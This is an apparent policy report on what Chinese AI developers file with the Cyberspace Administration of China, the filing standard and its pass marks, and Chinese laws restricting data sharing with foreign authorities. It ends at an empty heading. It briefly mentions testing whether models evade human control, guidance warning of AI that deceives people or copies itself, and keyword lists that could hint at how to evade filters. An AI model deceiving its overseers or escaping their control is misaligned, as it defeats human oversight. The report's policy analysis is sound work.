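# What Chinese AI developers must disclose to their own regulators and what foreign governments can learn

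## What Chinese AI developers disclose, and to whom

China requires companies to file their public-facing AI services with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national regulator of online content and data. Under the Guangzhou Municipal Government's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a filing guide for local companies, a company that wants to launch a chatbot submits a safety assessment, a description of its training data, the rules its data labellers followed, the list of keywords the service blocks, and a set of test questions. It also gives officials test accounts, some with moderation filters and some without, so they can compare the finished service with the underlying model. Provincial officials review the documents and test the model. If it passes, they forward the filing to the CAC's national office, which reviews it and tests the model again.

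If a foreign regulator asks the same company for the same test records, the company may first need permission from its own government. Article 36 of the Data Security Law of 2021 bars organisations in China from giving data stored on the mainland to foreign "justice or law enforcement institutions" without the Chinese authorities' approval (DigiChina's *Translation*, 2021). The law defines data as any record of information. Article 36 does not mention regulators. An agency that can fine a company or ban its product might well count as a law enforcement institution, but a testing institute might not, so a cautious company has reason to ask before it sends anything.

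Other governments care about this gap because the harm from a dangerous model would spread across borders. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, adds that leaders in Washington and Beijing who know nothing about the other side's testing and guardrails will assume it has dropped safety in order to win, and that this belief pushes both to go faster.

### The Chinese authorities

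Four Chinese bodies supervise the companies and dealings covered here. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) does most of the supervision of AI. It runs the filing systems, and Article 9 of the Cybersecurity Law, as translated by CSET (a technology policy centre at Georgetown University), puts the cyberspace departments in charge of coordinating cybersecurity as a whole. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees telecommunications and the software industry. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) links it to a state-led safety benchmark for AI models, aimed at problems such as data leaks and hallucinations. The Ministry of Public Security runs the police, who can require a company to hand over data in national security and criminal cases. The China Securities Regulatory Commission supervises the stock markets and listed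 companies. It has little to do with AI, but is included because of its long dispute with Washington over who may inspect Chinese auditors.

### Four audiences

A Chinese developer can disclose a lot to one audience and almost nothing to another. It has at least four audiences: Chinese regulators, the Chinese public, the public abroad, and foreign governments.

Chinese developers disclose the most to their home regulator, the CAC. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article by Bit Wise for the newsletter ChinaTalk, described the process from interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024. Procedures were changing constantly at the time, so some of its account may be out of date. A company gives officials access to the model before launch, and may have to retune it several times before the CAC is satisfied with its behavior. It is unclear what officials test, since the CAC had published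 nothing about it, but the lawyers and other insiders all expected content security to come first, which in China mainly means keeping forbidden political speech out of the answers. The CAC therefore probably knows a lot about what a chatbot will refuse to discuss, though it is much less certain that it knows whether the underlying model could help someone make a pathogen.

Very little of the file reaches Chinese users. Each entry in the public part of the Chinese algorithm register gives only the algorithm's name and category, the company, the application, its main purpose and a filing number, according to *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026). The CAC releases the entries in batches, as Word documents that readers have to download and combine. It also requires services to display their model's name and filing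 number, according to Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025). MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) puts the number of filed generative AI services at 748 by the end of 2025. Users can therefore check that a chatbot has passed, but not what it passed, how narrowly, or after how many attempts, and the CAC does not publish failures.

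State-linked testers do publish something more. In 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, tested 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of Jeff Ding's translation newsletter, CAICT rated two models high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable", but left most of the results anonymous. CAICT also reported that one Chinese reasoning model's rate of harmful output rose by 200% when testers tried to trick it. Users and foreign governments would want to know this, but it is of limited use without the model's name.

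Public disclosure can also exist without official review, as it does in Britain. Pi and colleagues compare the Chinese register with the British one, which covers algorithms in central government. British departments publish long entries in a searchable database, and no regulator reviews them. The entry for a domestic abuse risk assessment tool, registered for the Hampshire and Thames Valley police forces, included 46 risk factors and a promise of an impact assessment, which had still not appeared by 2025. A British reader can see far more than a Chinese one but has less reason to think that anyone in authority has checked it. The comparison is a little unfair, since the Chinese register deals with private companies and the British one with public bodies.

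Readers abroad can download the same Word documents and read whatever the companies choose to publish with their models, which is mostly not much. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) summarises a Reuters report on a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released since 2021. SemiAnalysis found published safety results for 31 models, nine of which had results at or before launch. For 813 models, it found no safety disclosure of any kind. The count covers only what companies published. They could have tested in private, and any company that filed a chatbot with the CAC had to submit a safety assessment.

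The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) has the same limitation. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, asks a panel of experts to grade companies, largely on public evidence. In July 2026 the panel gave Z.ai (Zhipu's international name) and Alibaba Cloud a D- and DeepSeek an F. It failed all three on risk assessment, and none had published a safety framework, a document that commits a company to particular tests and to particular responses if a model fails them. Yet reviewers for the *AI Safety Index* (2025), published seven months earlier, had commended practices that Chinese law makes compulsory. They thought that binding rules on labelling and incident reporting gave Chinese firms stronger baseline accountability than Western firms on some indicators. A company that reports to the CAC but publishes almost nothing would earn both judgments.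 Silence towards the public is not peculiar to China, since the American company xAI and the French company Mistral also got an F in 2026.

A foreign government has the same information as the foreign public, plus its own intelligence and its diplomats' conversations. It can also run its own tests if the developer has released an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. It has no right to see the file at the CAC. "Transparency" in the Chinese rules generally refers to what the home regulator can see, while in Western scorecards it generally refers to what the foreign public can see. Neither meaning covers how much a foreign government could find out if it needed to.

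### What a foreign government would want to know

For a powerful model the list is fairly short:

- **Dangerous-capability test results.** Can the model help someone design a pathogen or break into a computer network? Can it evade the control of the people running it? How hard did the testers try to draw the ability out?
- **Safeguards.** What stops a user from reaching those abilities, and how well does it hold up against someone determined to get round it?
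- **Serious incidents.** Has the model caused real harm, or behaved in a way its developer could not explain? Has anyone stolen it?
- **Models used only inside the company.** A developer may run a system for months on its own research before it releases anything, or may never release it.

The Future of Life Institute's graders look for much the same things. Their indicators cover dangerous-capability evaluations, protection of safeguards against tampering, and reporting of serious incidents to governments. Their questionnaire to companies also has a section on internal deployment. Of the three Chinese companies, only Z.ai returned the questionnaire.

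A foreign government could discover some of this on its own. It can test an open-weight model for dangerous abilities and attack its safeguards directly, although it will not see the extra filters that the developer adds to its own hosted service. But only the company knows about its incidents and internal models, unless it has told its home regulator.

The filing duty applies to services offered to the public, so companies need not file models they use only internally. ChinAI points to an interview with the law professor Zhang Linghan that describes oversight of the most advanced systems as depending mainly on researchers' ethical conduct and "timely reporting to the government", with no requirement of regular red-teaming (attempts by testers to make a system misbehave). Pi and colleagues are also unsure whether officials can verify the information they already receive. The Chinese government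 may therefore lack some of the information foreign governments want. Even a complete CAC file might contain many test questions about forbidden speech and nothing about pathogens.

### Four ways of learning it

The most direct method is inspection, in which a foreign authority examines documents, staff or systems itself. It relies least on what others report, but it is also the most intrusive, because inspectors see information they were not looking for. American inspectors have inspected Chinese audit firms since a 2022 agreement.

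In an information exchange, two governments tell each other things without examining each other's companies. Examples include the line that the United States and China agreed in September 2026 for reporting serious AI incidents to each other, and the talks around it. Sheehan argues that exchange is worth having even without trust. If Chinese officials say they take a risk seriously, the Americans cannot simply believe them, but several hours of technical discussion often show whether those officials have thought hard about the problem. Sheehan accepts that this is weaker evidence of what they will do than of what they understand. It also reveals very little about any particular model.

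An attestation is a formal statement by a home regulator that a named developer or model has met a stated requirement. The CAC might certify that a model passed a specific test of biological knowledge on a given date. A foreign government would learn that the model passed but would not see the supporting documents. The attestation's value depends on the test and on the regulator's competence and honesty.

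Mutual recognition turns such statements into a standing arrangement. Two governments agree in advance to accept, within a stated scope, approvals or test results issued under each other's rules. They normally do this to spare companies a second approval. An aircraft maker that has satisfied one authority, for example, can avoid repeating every test for another, which also saves the second authority's engineers time. Before agreeing, a sensible authority will want to study the other side's rules, observe tests and assess how competent its staff are, and it has to keep that assessment up to date afterwards. What it learns is a by-product of this checking, and is mostly about how the other government supervises, with much less about any single product.

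### Why the same document is safe at home and risky abroad

Disclosure to a regulator strengthens the government's control. A regulator that holds a company's test results can delay a launch or demand changes, and it knows whom to call when something goes wrong. Pi and colleagues conclude that the Chinese register puts oversight and administrative control ahead of public transparency, as one would expect of a system whose main reader is the regulator.

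The same documents would also be useful to rivals. The keyword list shows the CAC that a chatbot blocks what it should, but a foreign intelligence service could use it to learn which topics worry the Chinese state and get hints on how to word messages to evade the filters. Results from the unfiltered test account would show an attacker where the model fails. The labelling rules and the description of the training data are trade secrets that a competitor would pay for.

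*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reported a talk by Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché at the American embassy in Beijing who favours dialogue with China on AI. Chu argued partly that without dialogue the United States would lose the chance to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". That argument gives Beijing a strong reason to say as little as possible. American companies would similarly worry that sending their results to the CAC could expose their own vulnerabilities. Sheehan notes that testing for a dangerous ability can be close to learning how to build it, so even an exchange purely about safety may give the other side useful knowledge.

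Chinese writers on arms control often also argue that openness harms the weaker side more. A state with few missiles relies partly on its enemy not knowing how many it has or where they are, while a state with a large arsenal loses little by publishing the numbers. The argument applies only partly to AI, because once a developer releases open weights, every foreign government can already measure what the model can do.

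## Algorithm filing and generative AI filing with the Cyberspace Administration

A company that offers its own chatbot to the Chinese public normally files twice with the CAC. Algorithm filing (*suanfa beian*) dates from 2022 and consists of an online form with a self-assessment of the algorithm's risks. Generative AI filing has developed alongside it since 2023 and requires additional documents and testing by officials. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Fangda Partners, call the combination "dual filing" in *Cybersecurity 2026* and note that a product with no generative function needs only the algorithm filing. A lighter procedure, application registration (*dengji*), covers services that call a model already on file.

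### From recommendation feeds to chatbots

The filing duties apply only to services with "public opinion properties" or the capacity for "social mobilization". This wording is older than any of the AI rules. It comes from 2018 CAC regulations, translated in DigiChina's *New Rules Target Public Opinion and Mobilization Online in China* (2018), which dealt with people organising online, not with what a model can do. Article 2 covers forums, blogs, chat rooms, short videos, live streaming, mini-apps, and any other service that gives the public a channel for its opinions or could incite people to engage in a specific activity. Companies running such services had to assess their own security and send a report to the local CAC office and the police, in most cases before launch. They had to check, among other things, whether they verified users' real identities, kept logs of what users posted, and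 could help the police with investigations.

The first rules to require algorithm filing took effect on 1 March 2022 and covered recommendation algorithms, such as those that choose what appears in a video feed. Under Article 24, as translated in DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), a provider whose service meets the 2018 test must report its name, the form of the service, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment and a text for publication. It must file within ten working days of starting the service. Article 27 separately requires a security assessment. The definition of a recommendation algorithm already included "generative or synthetic" types, so the CAC had a legal basis for regulating generative AI some months before ChatGPT existed.

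Rules on "deep synthesis" followed in January 2023. The term covers technology that generates or edits text, voices, faces, video and virtual scenes, so it overlaps almost entirely with generative AI. The *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), available in AGORA, a public archive of AI laws, repeat the filing duty in Article 19 and extend it to "technical supporters", the firms that supply the technology behind somebody else's service. According to Bit Wise, Baidu filed its Ernie model twice, as a service provider for its consumer app and as a technical supporter for its business customers.

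The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (AGORA, 2023) took effect in August 2023. Article 17 tells providers that meet the same test to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms under the 2022 provisions. The text added nothing to the existing requirements, but in practice the CAC built a much harder procedure on top of the old one. Pi and colleagues find no explicit legal basis for the offline part of this procedure, in which companies and local officials go back and forth over documents and tests. One Chinese lawyer whom Bit Wise interviewed thought that the practice had started first and that formal law might follow.

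Wang Yuwei and Yang Xinru, of the law firm Guantao, advise companies to read the filing trigger broadly, since officials may apply it to anyone who provides information services to the public. Pi and colleagues conclude that in practice it covers every public-facing AI service in China, including image generators and programming interfaces open to users, wherever the developer is based. Industry insiders told Bit Wise that in some cases it had even been applied to products meant only for businesses. Even the maker of a chatbot that suggests recipes, which has little to do with public opinion, would be unwise to assume it is exempt.

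### One chatbot, two procedures

Suppose a company in Guangzhou has trained its own model and wants to launch a chatbot. It starts with the algorithm filing, which it does entirely online. Under the Guangzhou Municipal Government's filing guide, the company must first register itself, and it can enter information about the algorithm only after officials approve its registration details. It uploads its business licence and its legal representative's identity documents. It must also name one person responsible for the algorithm and prove that this person works there.

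*What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance* (Sheehan and Du, 2022) describes the filing form using screenshots from the CAC's user manual. For the algorithm, companies have to name each open-source or self-built dataset they trained on, say where it came from, and state whether the algorithm takes in biometric or other personal information. For the product, they have to state how users reach each function, how many people use the service each month and how it protects minors.

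The self-assessment is the most important part. Pi and colleagues show that the CAC provides a different template for each of seven types of algorithm. A company with a recommendation feed has to explain how it keeps content diverse, while a chatbot company instead has to cover the security of its model and data. Both have to describe how they manage the wider "content ecosystem". Finally, the company drafts the plain-language text that the public will see.

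Under Article 25 of the 2022 provisions, officials grant the filing within 30 working days of receiving complete materials. Incomplete materials are the only ground for refusal in that article. The lawyers in Bit Wise's article described this stage as largely a formality.

The generative AI filing is much harder. The company asks the provincial CAC office for a form, tests its own chatbot and writes up the results. It submits the safety assessment, keyword list, test questions and test accounts, along with a service agreement, a privacy policy and details of its programming interface. It also submits its data annotation rules, which show officials what the company taught its model to treat as a good answer. If the provincial officials are not satisfied, the company rewrites the documents or, in the guide's terms, adjusts the model's capabilities, and then submits everything again. A company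 that fails the second review, at the CAC's national office, has to start the generative AI filing again.

One lawyer told Bit Wise that a company can't really fail permanently, because it can change a model that falls short and try again, though some may repeat this process for a long time. Several lawyers had heard that the CAC pays outside agencies to do the testing, but Bit Wise could not identify any. Some people said provincial offices ran their own tests, while others said the offices only forwarded papers, and this may have varied by province. According to the Guangzhou guide, its province does the testing.

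The procedure seems to have become faster. Beijing officials announced in February 2026 that they had cut the average filing time to two months by giving companies individual guidance, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). The average presumably excludes companies that have not yet completed the process.

Once the chatbot has its filing number, the company has ten working days to report any change in the information it filed, and twenty to cancel the filing if it closes the service. It is unclear whether a new version of the model counts as a change. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), its notice of filings for September and October, records a change to the filed information of only one service, when more than 1,100 were on the list. Developers update their models far more often than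 that, so either most updates do not count as changes or officials handle them less publicly. A filing may therefore describe a model that was replaced some time ago, even if officials and companies keep in touch after launch, as Bit Wise's sources suggested.

If the company had built its chatbot on somebody else's filed model, it could have used application registration. It would still have prepared most of the documents, but not the safety assessment report, and the local CAC office would have issued the number.

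A company that ignores these requirements risks only a small fine. The 2022 provisions set it at 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, and it applies only if the company refuses to correct the problem after a warning. Losing the service is a bigger threat. Article 13 of the deep-synthesis rules requires app stores to check filings, and Pi and colleagues report that some stores have removed apps that did not comply and now ask for an algorithm filing number before listing a new one. Shenzhen has also rewarded filing, offering subsidies of up to a million yuan per filed algorithm, ten times the maximum fine.

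### The national standard and its pass marks

Companies preparing a generative AI filing follow a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which appears in English in CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The Chinese authorities issued it in April 2025, and it took effect that November. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, which companies may in principle ignore, but Pi and colleagues describe it as the de facto benchmark for the filing. Its requirements cover training data, the model and the service's safety measures, and they continue after launch, including monitoring of the model's output.

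Testing methods take up more than half of the standard's Chinese text. They are in an annex labelled informative, meaning it offers a reference method but allows others. The list of risks to test for is in another informative annex. This gives provincial officials considerable discretion to decide what is enough.

The clearest numerical pass marks are in the 2024 technical document that preceded the standard, available as AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*. It required companies to reject any source of training data if more than 5% of the content was illegal or harmful. They needed at least 10,000 blocked keywords and at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers they sampled had to be acceptable. The chatbot had to refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5% of harmless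 questions. These figures show the type of test that Chinese companies prepare for, but they may differ from the current pass marks.

The last of those limits is sensible because it stops companies from passing with a chatbot that refuses to talk about anything. But a pass mark of 90% only makes sense for harms where occasional failures are tolerable. The CAC can accept one politically awkward answer in ten about modern Chinese history and ask for improvements, but a chatbot that correctly and completely answers one in ten questions about making a pathogen should not pass. Testers who worry about that would want to know the best answer a determined user could extract, which an average over 2,000 questions doesn't show.

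CSET is also unsure how far the CAC can enforce the stricter parts of the 2025 standard. Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly. The standard asks them, for example, to establish procedures for keeping personal information and unlicensed copyrighted works out of their training data, and checking this from outside would take a lot of work.

### What the CAC receives and what it publishes

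The public register contains six fields. The table shows them alongside the documents and details listed for the two filings by Pi and colleagues and the Guangzhou guide.

| Subject | The CAC receives | The public can read |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Business licence, identity documents, name of the person responsible for the algorithm, signed commitment | Company name |
| Algorithm | Training datasets and their sources, model architecture, logic of the algorithm, self-assessment of risks | Algorithm name and category |
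| Product | Ways of reaching each function, monthly users, personalization controls, protection of minors | Application name and main purpose |
| Generative model | Safety assessment, annotation rules, keyword list, test questions, test accounts, user agreement | The user agreement |
| Result | Everything that happened during the review | Filing number |

The company's own public text adds a little to this by explaining in general terms how the algorithm works and what it is for. Sheehan and Du looked at the text for the "hot search" list on Weibo, a Chinese social network. It describes a method anyone could have guessed, which is to add up how much people search for, discuss and share a topic, and multiply the total by an "interaction rate coefficient".

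The register is more useful when its entries are read together. Pi and colleagues compiled the CAC's documents and counted 5,822 algorithms from 3,787 companies and other organisations by November 2025. About three quarters had filed only one. Tencent had the most, with 33, followed by ByteDance with 23 and Baidu with 19. DeepSeek had two, the first of which appeared in the June 2024 batch, seven months before the company became famous abroad. A foreign reader could have found that entry at the time, but nothing in it would have suggested that DeepSeek was worth a closer look. The number of filings reflects how many products a company has, so a small laboratory with one very capable model will always be near the bottom.

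Generative AI made up nearly 88% of the algorithm register, and services offered directly to users made up 67.3%, or about 3,900 entries. The CAC counted far fewer services under the generative AI filing, 748 at the end of 2025, even after adding the 435 registered applications that MLex lists beside them. Some of the gap is probably double counting, since one product can use several algorithms. But the gap also suggests that many generative products only go through the easier algorithm filing, as Bit Wise heard in 2024.

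Both totals have grown quickly since. The 2026 figures come from the Cyberspace Administration of China, Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information* (2026), and Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) and *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026).

| End of month | Generative AI services filed | Applications registered |
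|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| February 2026 | 796 | 481 |
| June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The CAC completed 497 generative AI filings in ten months, compared with 446 in all of 2025. Registrations more than doubled. If each filing really involves reviews and tests at both the provincial and national levels, this is a heavy workload that must limit the time spent on each model. In 2024 a lawyer told Bit Wise that the CAC was already struggling to keep up and was considering reserving the thorough procedure for a smaller group of high-risk models.

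The list has also begun to include services that run on the phone itself. Seven completed filing in July and August 2026, and three more in September and October. Foreign companies file too. According to a headline on the page of Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026), Apple has extended the filing for Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, to tablets and laptops.

### Is it a licence?

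Bit Wise compares passages by two scholars of Chinese AI policy who disagree about whether registration amounts to licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar, reported that, according to lawyers, many AI firms now only register their security assessments with local CAC offices and need no licence before they launch. Matt Sheehan, the Carnegie Endowment researcher who also co-wrote the study of the user manual, argued that regulators had begun to treat registration as a licensing regime by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied that a model was safe.

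The legal texts support Zhang's view. The 2022 provisions let a company file up to ten working days after it starts the service, whereas a licence is normally needed before launch. Officials check that the papers are complete. The drafters also referred to permits explicitly when they meant them. Article 13 of the same provisions requires a permit for online news services, and Article 23 of the generative AI measures refers separately to any administrative permits that other laws may require.

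Chinese legal writers also disagree about the legal nature of algorithm filing. Liu Tianlong (2025) describes the dispute in *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善* and proposes settling it by treating filing as an "administrative fact", which roughly means that officials record something without granting a right. *生成式人工智能算法备案的现状检视与路向探索* (2025), an article on filing for generative AI, argues that the authority's duty is to receive the materials and review the procedure.

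Companies' experience supports Sheehan's view. They give officials access to a chatbot before launch, change the model when officials ask, and may not offer the service until they receive a filing number. Pi and colleagues therefore classify the Chinese system as pre-market approval, although they studied it on paper and did not observe officials at work. They also note that application registration is mainly for record-keeping.

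Much of the disagreement goes away once the procedures are separated. Algorithm filing creates a record, and application registration does more or less the same. The generative AI filing is in effect a licence for a company that has its own model and a public chatbot. Zhang's description may have been accurate for many firms, since most do not train their own models.

Because the generative AI filing is not formally a licence, the CAC can ask for more from one year to the next without changing any law. A formal licence under Chinese law would come with criteria and deadlines, and a company that was refused one could challenge the decision on that basis. Companies may well dislike the CAC's flexibility, but if Beijing decided to test for dangerous capabilities before release, it could start by adding questions to the existing procedure.

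### What the tests cover

Regulators do not appear to receive source code. Sheehan and Du found no sign in the manual or in further reporting that the CAC had gained direct access to companies' algorithms, as some commentators assumed when it opened the register in 2022. The Guangzhou list for the generative AI filing does not require code or the model's trained parameters either. Officials get accounts and an interface, so they can query the model but cannot examine its internal workings. They can demand more during an inspection, when Article 19 of the generative AI measures obliges the provider to explain its training data, its labelling rules and how its algorithm works, and to give technical help.

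It is unclear whether CAC officials could make use of more information. Sheehan and Du mention a report of a meeting at which ByteDance employees resorted to metaphors and simplified language to help the officials understand them. That was in 2022 or earlier, and the officials have since reviewed more than a thousand generative AI services, so they have probably learned a lot.

The available texts suggest that regulators have learned most about the content models generate. Article 4 of the generative AI measures requires providers to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and lists the material they must keep out: incitement to subversion or separatism, terrorism, extremism, ethnic hatred, violence, obscenity and false information. It also requires them to prevent discrimination and respect privacy and intellectual property. No item deals with biological weapons, hacking or a model that evades human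 control. An official could fit some of these risks under "endangering national security", but someone would have to write a test for them.

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", according to the translator's note in CSET's *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service*, so the standard's title appears in English both ways. A Western reader who sees that a Chinese company has submitted a "safety assessment" may assume it includes tests for dangerous capabilities, which the filing does not have to include.

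The guidance also mentions wider risks. The 2024 technical document told providers to watch for long-term risks, including AI that could deceive people or copy itself, and for the use of models to write malware or make biological and chemical weapons, but it set no pass mark for any of them. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which Chinese standards and cybersecurity bodies issued in September 2025, discusses weapons knowledge and loss of control at more length, but it is guidance and creates no filing duty. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, adds an article on AI that commits the state in general terms to better risk monitoring and supervision, but it doesn't set a particular test either.

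The binding rules added so far address other matters. In April 2026 the CAC and four other departments issued measures on chatbots that imitate a human companion. The measures set security requirements for every stage of such a service, including its closure, and forbid providers to pass users' conversations to third parties, according to GMT8 Press' *Personified interactive service providers are not allowed to provide user interaction data* (2026). The measures took effect in July, and the first companion service appeared in the CAC's count of completed filings that autumn. Enforcement has a similar emphasis. The law firm Merits & Tree reports in its AI digest for July 2026 that the first stage of a CAC campaign against misuse of AI had dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant products and removed over six million pieces of illegal information.

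Officials may still ask models about pathogens, since they have unfiltered accounts, and some companies may include such questions in their own test sets. But no published rule requires them to, and there is no published standard for doing it well. Testing properly for dangerous biological knowledge takes specialists and a lot of time. With around 50 new filings a month, the CAC seems unlikely to test more than a few models this way, if it tests any.

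### What escapes filing

Article 2 of the generative AI measures contains a large exemption for companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. In May 2024 the Chinese technology outlet 36kr estimated that China had 305 large models, of which only about 45% had completed filing. Bit Wise points out that the rest had not necessarily failed, since academic institutions had built 60 of them and may never have planned a public service.

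The exemption is a poor model for a foreign government worried about the most capable systems, because it covers models that a developer uses only in its own research. It also covers services that a company sells only abroad, and Bit Wise suggested that some companies might launch overseas first while they waited for a decision in China. It is unclear whether products sold only to businesses must be filed. Article 2 seems to exempt them, but officials have sometimes wanted them filed anyway.

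The measures regulate services and do not mention the release of weights, so they also fit open-weight models poorly. DeepSeek runs a public chatbot in China, so the CAC has a file on that chatbot, which gives it some knowledge of the underlying model. If another company published equally capable weights but offered no service to the mainland public, the CAC might know no more about the model than anyone else who downloaded it.

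## Chinese laws on giving data to foreign authorities

A company that completes the generative AI filing has a safety assessment, a set of test questions and a record of how its model answered them. Several Chinese laws limit how much of this the company can give to foreign authorities. Most are blocking statutes, which forbid people or companies to comply with certain foreign demands unless their own government approves. China passed the first of these in 2018 and the latest in April 2026.

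| Rules | Whom they bind | What they bar without approval | Who can approve | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Criminal Judicial Assistance Law (2018) | Organisations and individuals in China | Giving evidence or help to foreign criminal proceedings | "Competent authorities", of which there are several | None in the law itself |
| Data Security Law, Article 36 (2021) | Organisations and individuals in China | Giving data stored on the mainland to foreign justice or law enforcement institutions | Unnamed "competent authorities" | Up to 5 million yuan and loss of the business licence; up to 500,000 yuan for the staff responsible |
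| Personal Information Protection Law, Article 41 (2021) | Anyone who handles personal information | Giving personal information stored in China to the same institutions | Unnamed "competent authorities" | Up to 50 million yuan or 5% of annual turnover, under the law's general penalty clause |
| State secrets rules | Everyone | Giving state secrets to anyone abroad | State bodies, under separate secrecy procedures | Prison, or the death penalty in the gravest cases |
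| State Council regulations (April 2026) | Everyone | Carrying out, or helping with, foreign measures that China has found improper | Ministry of Justice, through an interdepartmental procedure | Fines, trade and travel bans, loss of data links abroad |

### The 2018 law on criminal evidence

The 2018 law covers only criminal cases. It would matter to an AI developer if, for example, foreign prosecutors were investigating someone who had used its model to write malware. Liu and Qiu of the law firm King & Wood Mallesons write that before the law, a Chinese lawyer could black out the sensitive parts of a company's documents and send the rest directly to foreign investigators. Witnesses often travelled to Hong Kong for interviews. Foreign prosecutors now have to go through the Chinese government, which can refuse. The law firm Han Kun (2024) wrote that the wait is usually six months to a year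 but sometimes several years, and that it was unclear which authority is responsible for what.

The lack of penalties soon weakened the law abroad. In December 2017 American prosecutors had subpoenaed records from three Chinese banks while investigating a Hong Kong company over sanctions on North Korea. The banks replied that the new law forbade them to hand over the records, and that the United States should use the legal assistance agreement the two countries had signed in 2000. According to Liu and Qiu, the federal court in Washington saw no evidence that China had ever punished anyone under the law and dismissed the risk of punishment as "pure speculation". It also thought the 2000 agreement had not worked well. In April 2019 the court fined each bank $50,000 a day until the bank complied, and the appeals court upheld the order.

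The drafters of the Data Security Law may have had this case in mind. Zhou, Li and Chen (2021) reported in *How would the Data Security Law Impact Cross-Border Compliance Investigations and Litigations?* that the first draft had no penalty for unapproved disclosure, the second had a maximum of 1 million yuan, and the final law raised this to 5 million. Borak, in *China to punish data exports to overseas courts*, pointed out that the penalty also shields Chinese companies from foreign pressure. A company that can show a foreign judge it would be fined has a better excuse for refusing. The maximum fine is ten times the law's maximum for a company that refuses to give data to the Chinese police, which is 500,000 yuan.

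### Article 36, word by word

Under the first sentence of Article 36, the Chinese authorities handle foreign requests for data according to laws and treaties, or by "equality and reciprocity" (DigiChina's translation). The second sentence bans handing over data without approval. Disclosure is therefore still possible, but the Chinese government decides whether to allow it.

Asking for permission can work when everyone knows whom to ask. The Securities Law has a similar rule for documents about securities business. Liu and Qiu describe an American investigation of a Chinese company listed in the United States, in which the company told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that it needed permission from the China Securities Regulatory Commission. The SEC then sent the Chinese regulator a formal request and eventually got the documents, after Chinese lawyers had reviewed them.

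Article 36 doesn't name the authority that can approve a disclosure, and this can prevent a company from disclosing data even when no official has refused. *China's Restriction & Regulation On Submitting Local Data To Foreign Courts* (Deng and Dai, 2023) describes a case in which the European Commission asked a Chinese company for its supply agreements with an American firm under antitrust investigation. The company explained that it had tried every means of finding out who could approve the disclosure and had failed. The Commission accepted this and dropped its request.

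The article also came to cover more situations with each version. According to WilmerHale (2020), the first draft applied where foreign law enforcement bodies needed to retrieve data stored in China. The second draft added judicial bodies. The final text dropped the condition that the foreign body must have asked for the data.

Lawyers disagree about what that last change means. Zhou and colleagues, of the Chinese firm Global Law Office, conclude that it also bars companies from volunteering data, and that even financial filings with the SEC need approval. Deng and Dai, of Dentons, wrote almost two years later that the wording does not necessarily prohibit voluntary disclosure and that the Ministry of Justice had not clearly answered the question. The stricter reading fits the drafting history better. But Chinese companies listed in New York have kept filing reports there, so officials probably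 don't apply the article to everything it could cover.

Where the data is stored also matters. According to Zhou and colleagues, Article 36 generally does not cover data that a company generates in China but stores abroad from the start. However, they think a company in China still needs approval to give a foreign authority data that it has already moved abroad. Liu and Qiu see no violation if a foreign parent company gives its own authorities data that is already overseas. They find the law unclear if the parent collects the data from China only after receiving a subpoena.

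### Personal information and state secrets

Article 41 of the Personal Information Protection Law repeats the rule for personal information. It would apply, for example, to safety records that include real users' conversations. A developer could avoid much of the problem by removing anything that identifies the users. The law firm Cooley noted that the article leaves open how to obtain approval and whether information still counts as "stored" in China after a company has lawfully transferred it abroad.

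State secrets rules apply regardless of the recipient, so sharing documents with a university or a journalist is no safer than sharing them with a prosecutor. Test results for a commercial chatbot would not normally be secret. Results could be secret if the developer had tested a model for the armed forces, or if officials had classified their own comments on them. Article 111 of the Criminal Law makes it a crime to give state secrets or "intelligence" unlawfully to anyone abroad. A company unsure whether its documents are secret would be foolish to decide alone.

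### The April 2026 regulations

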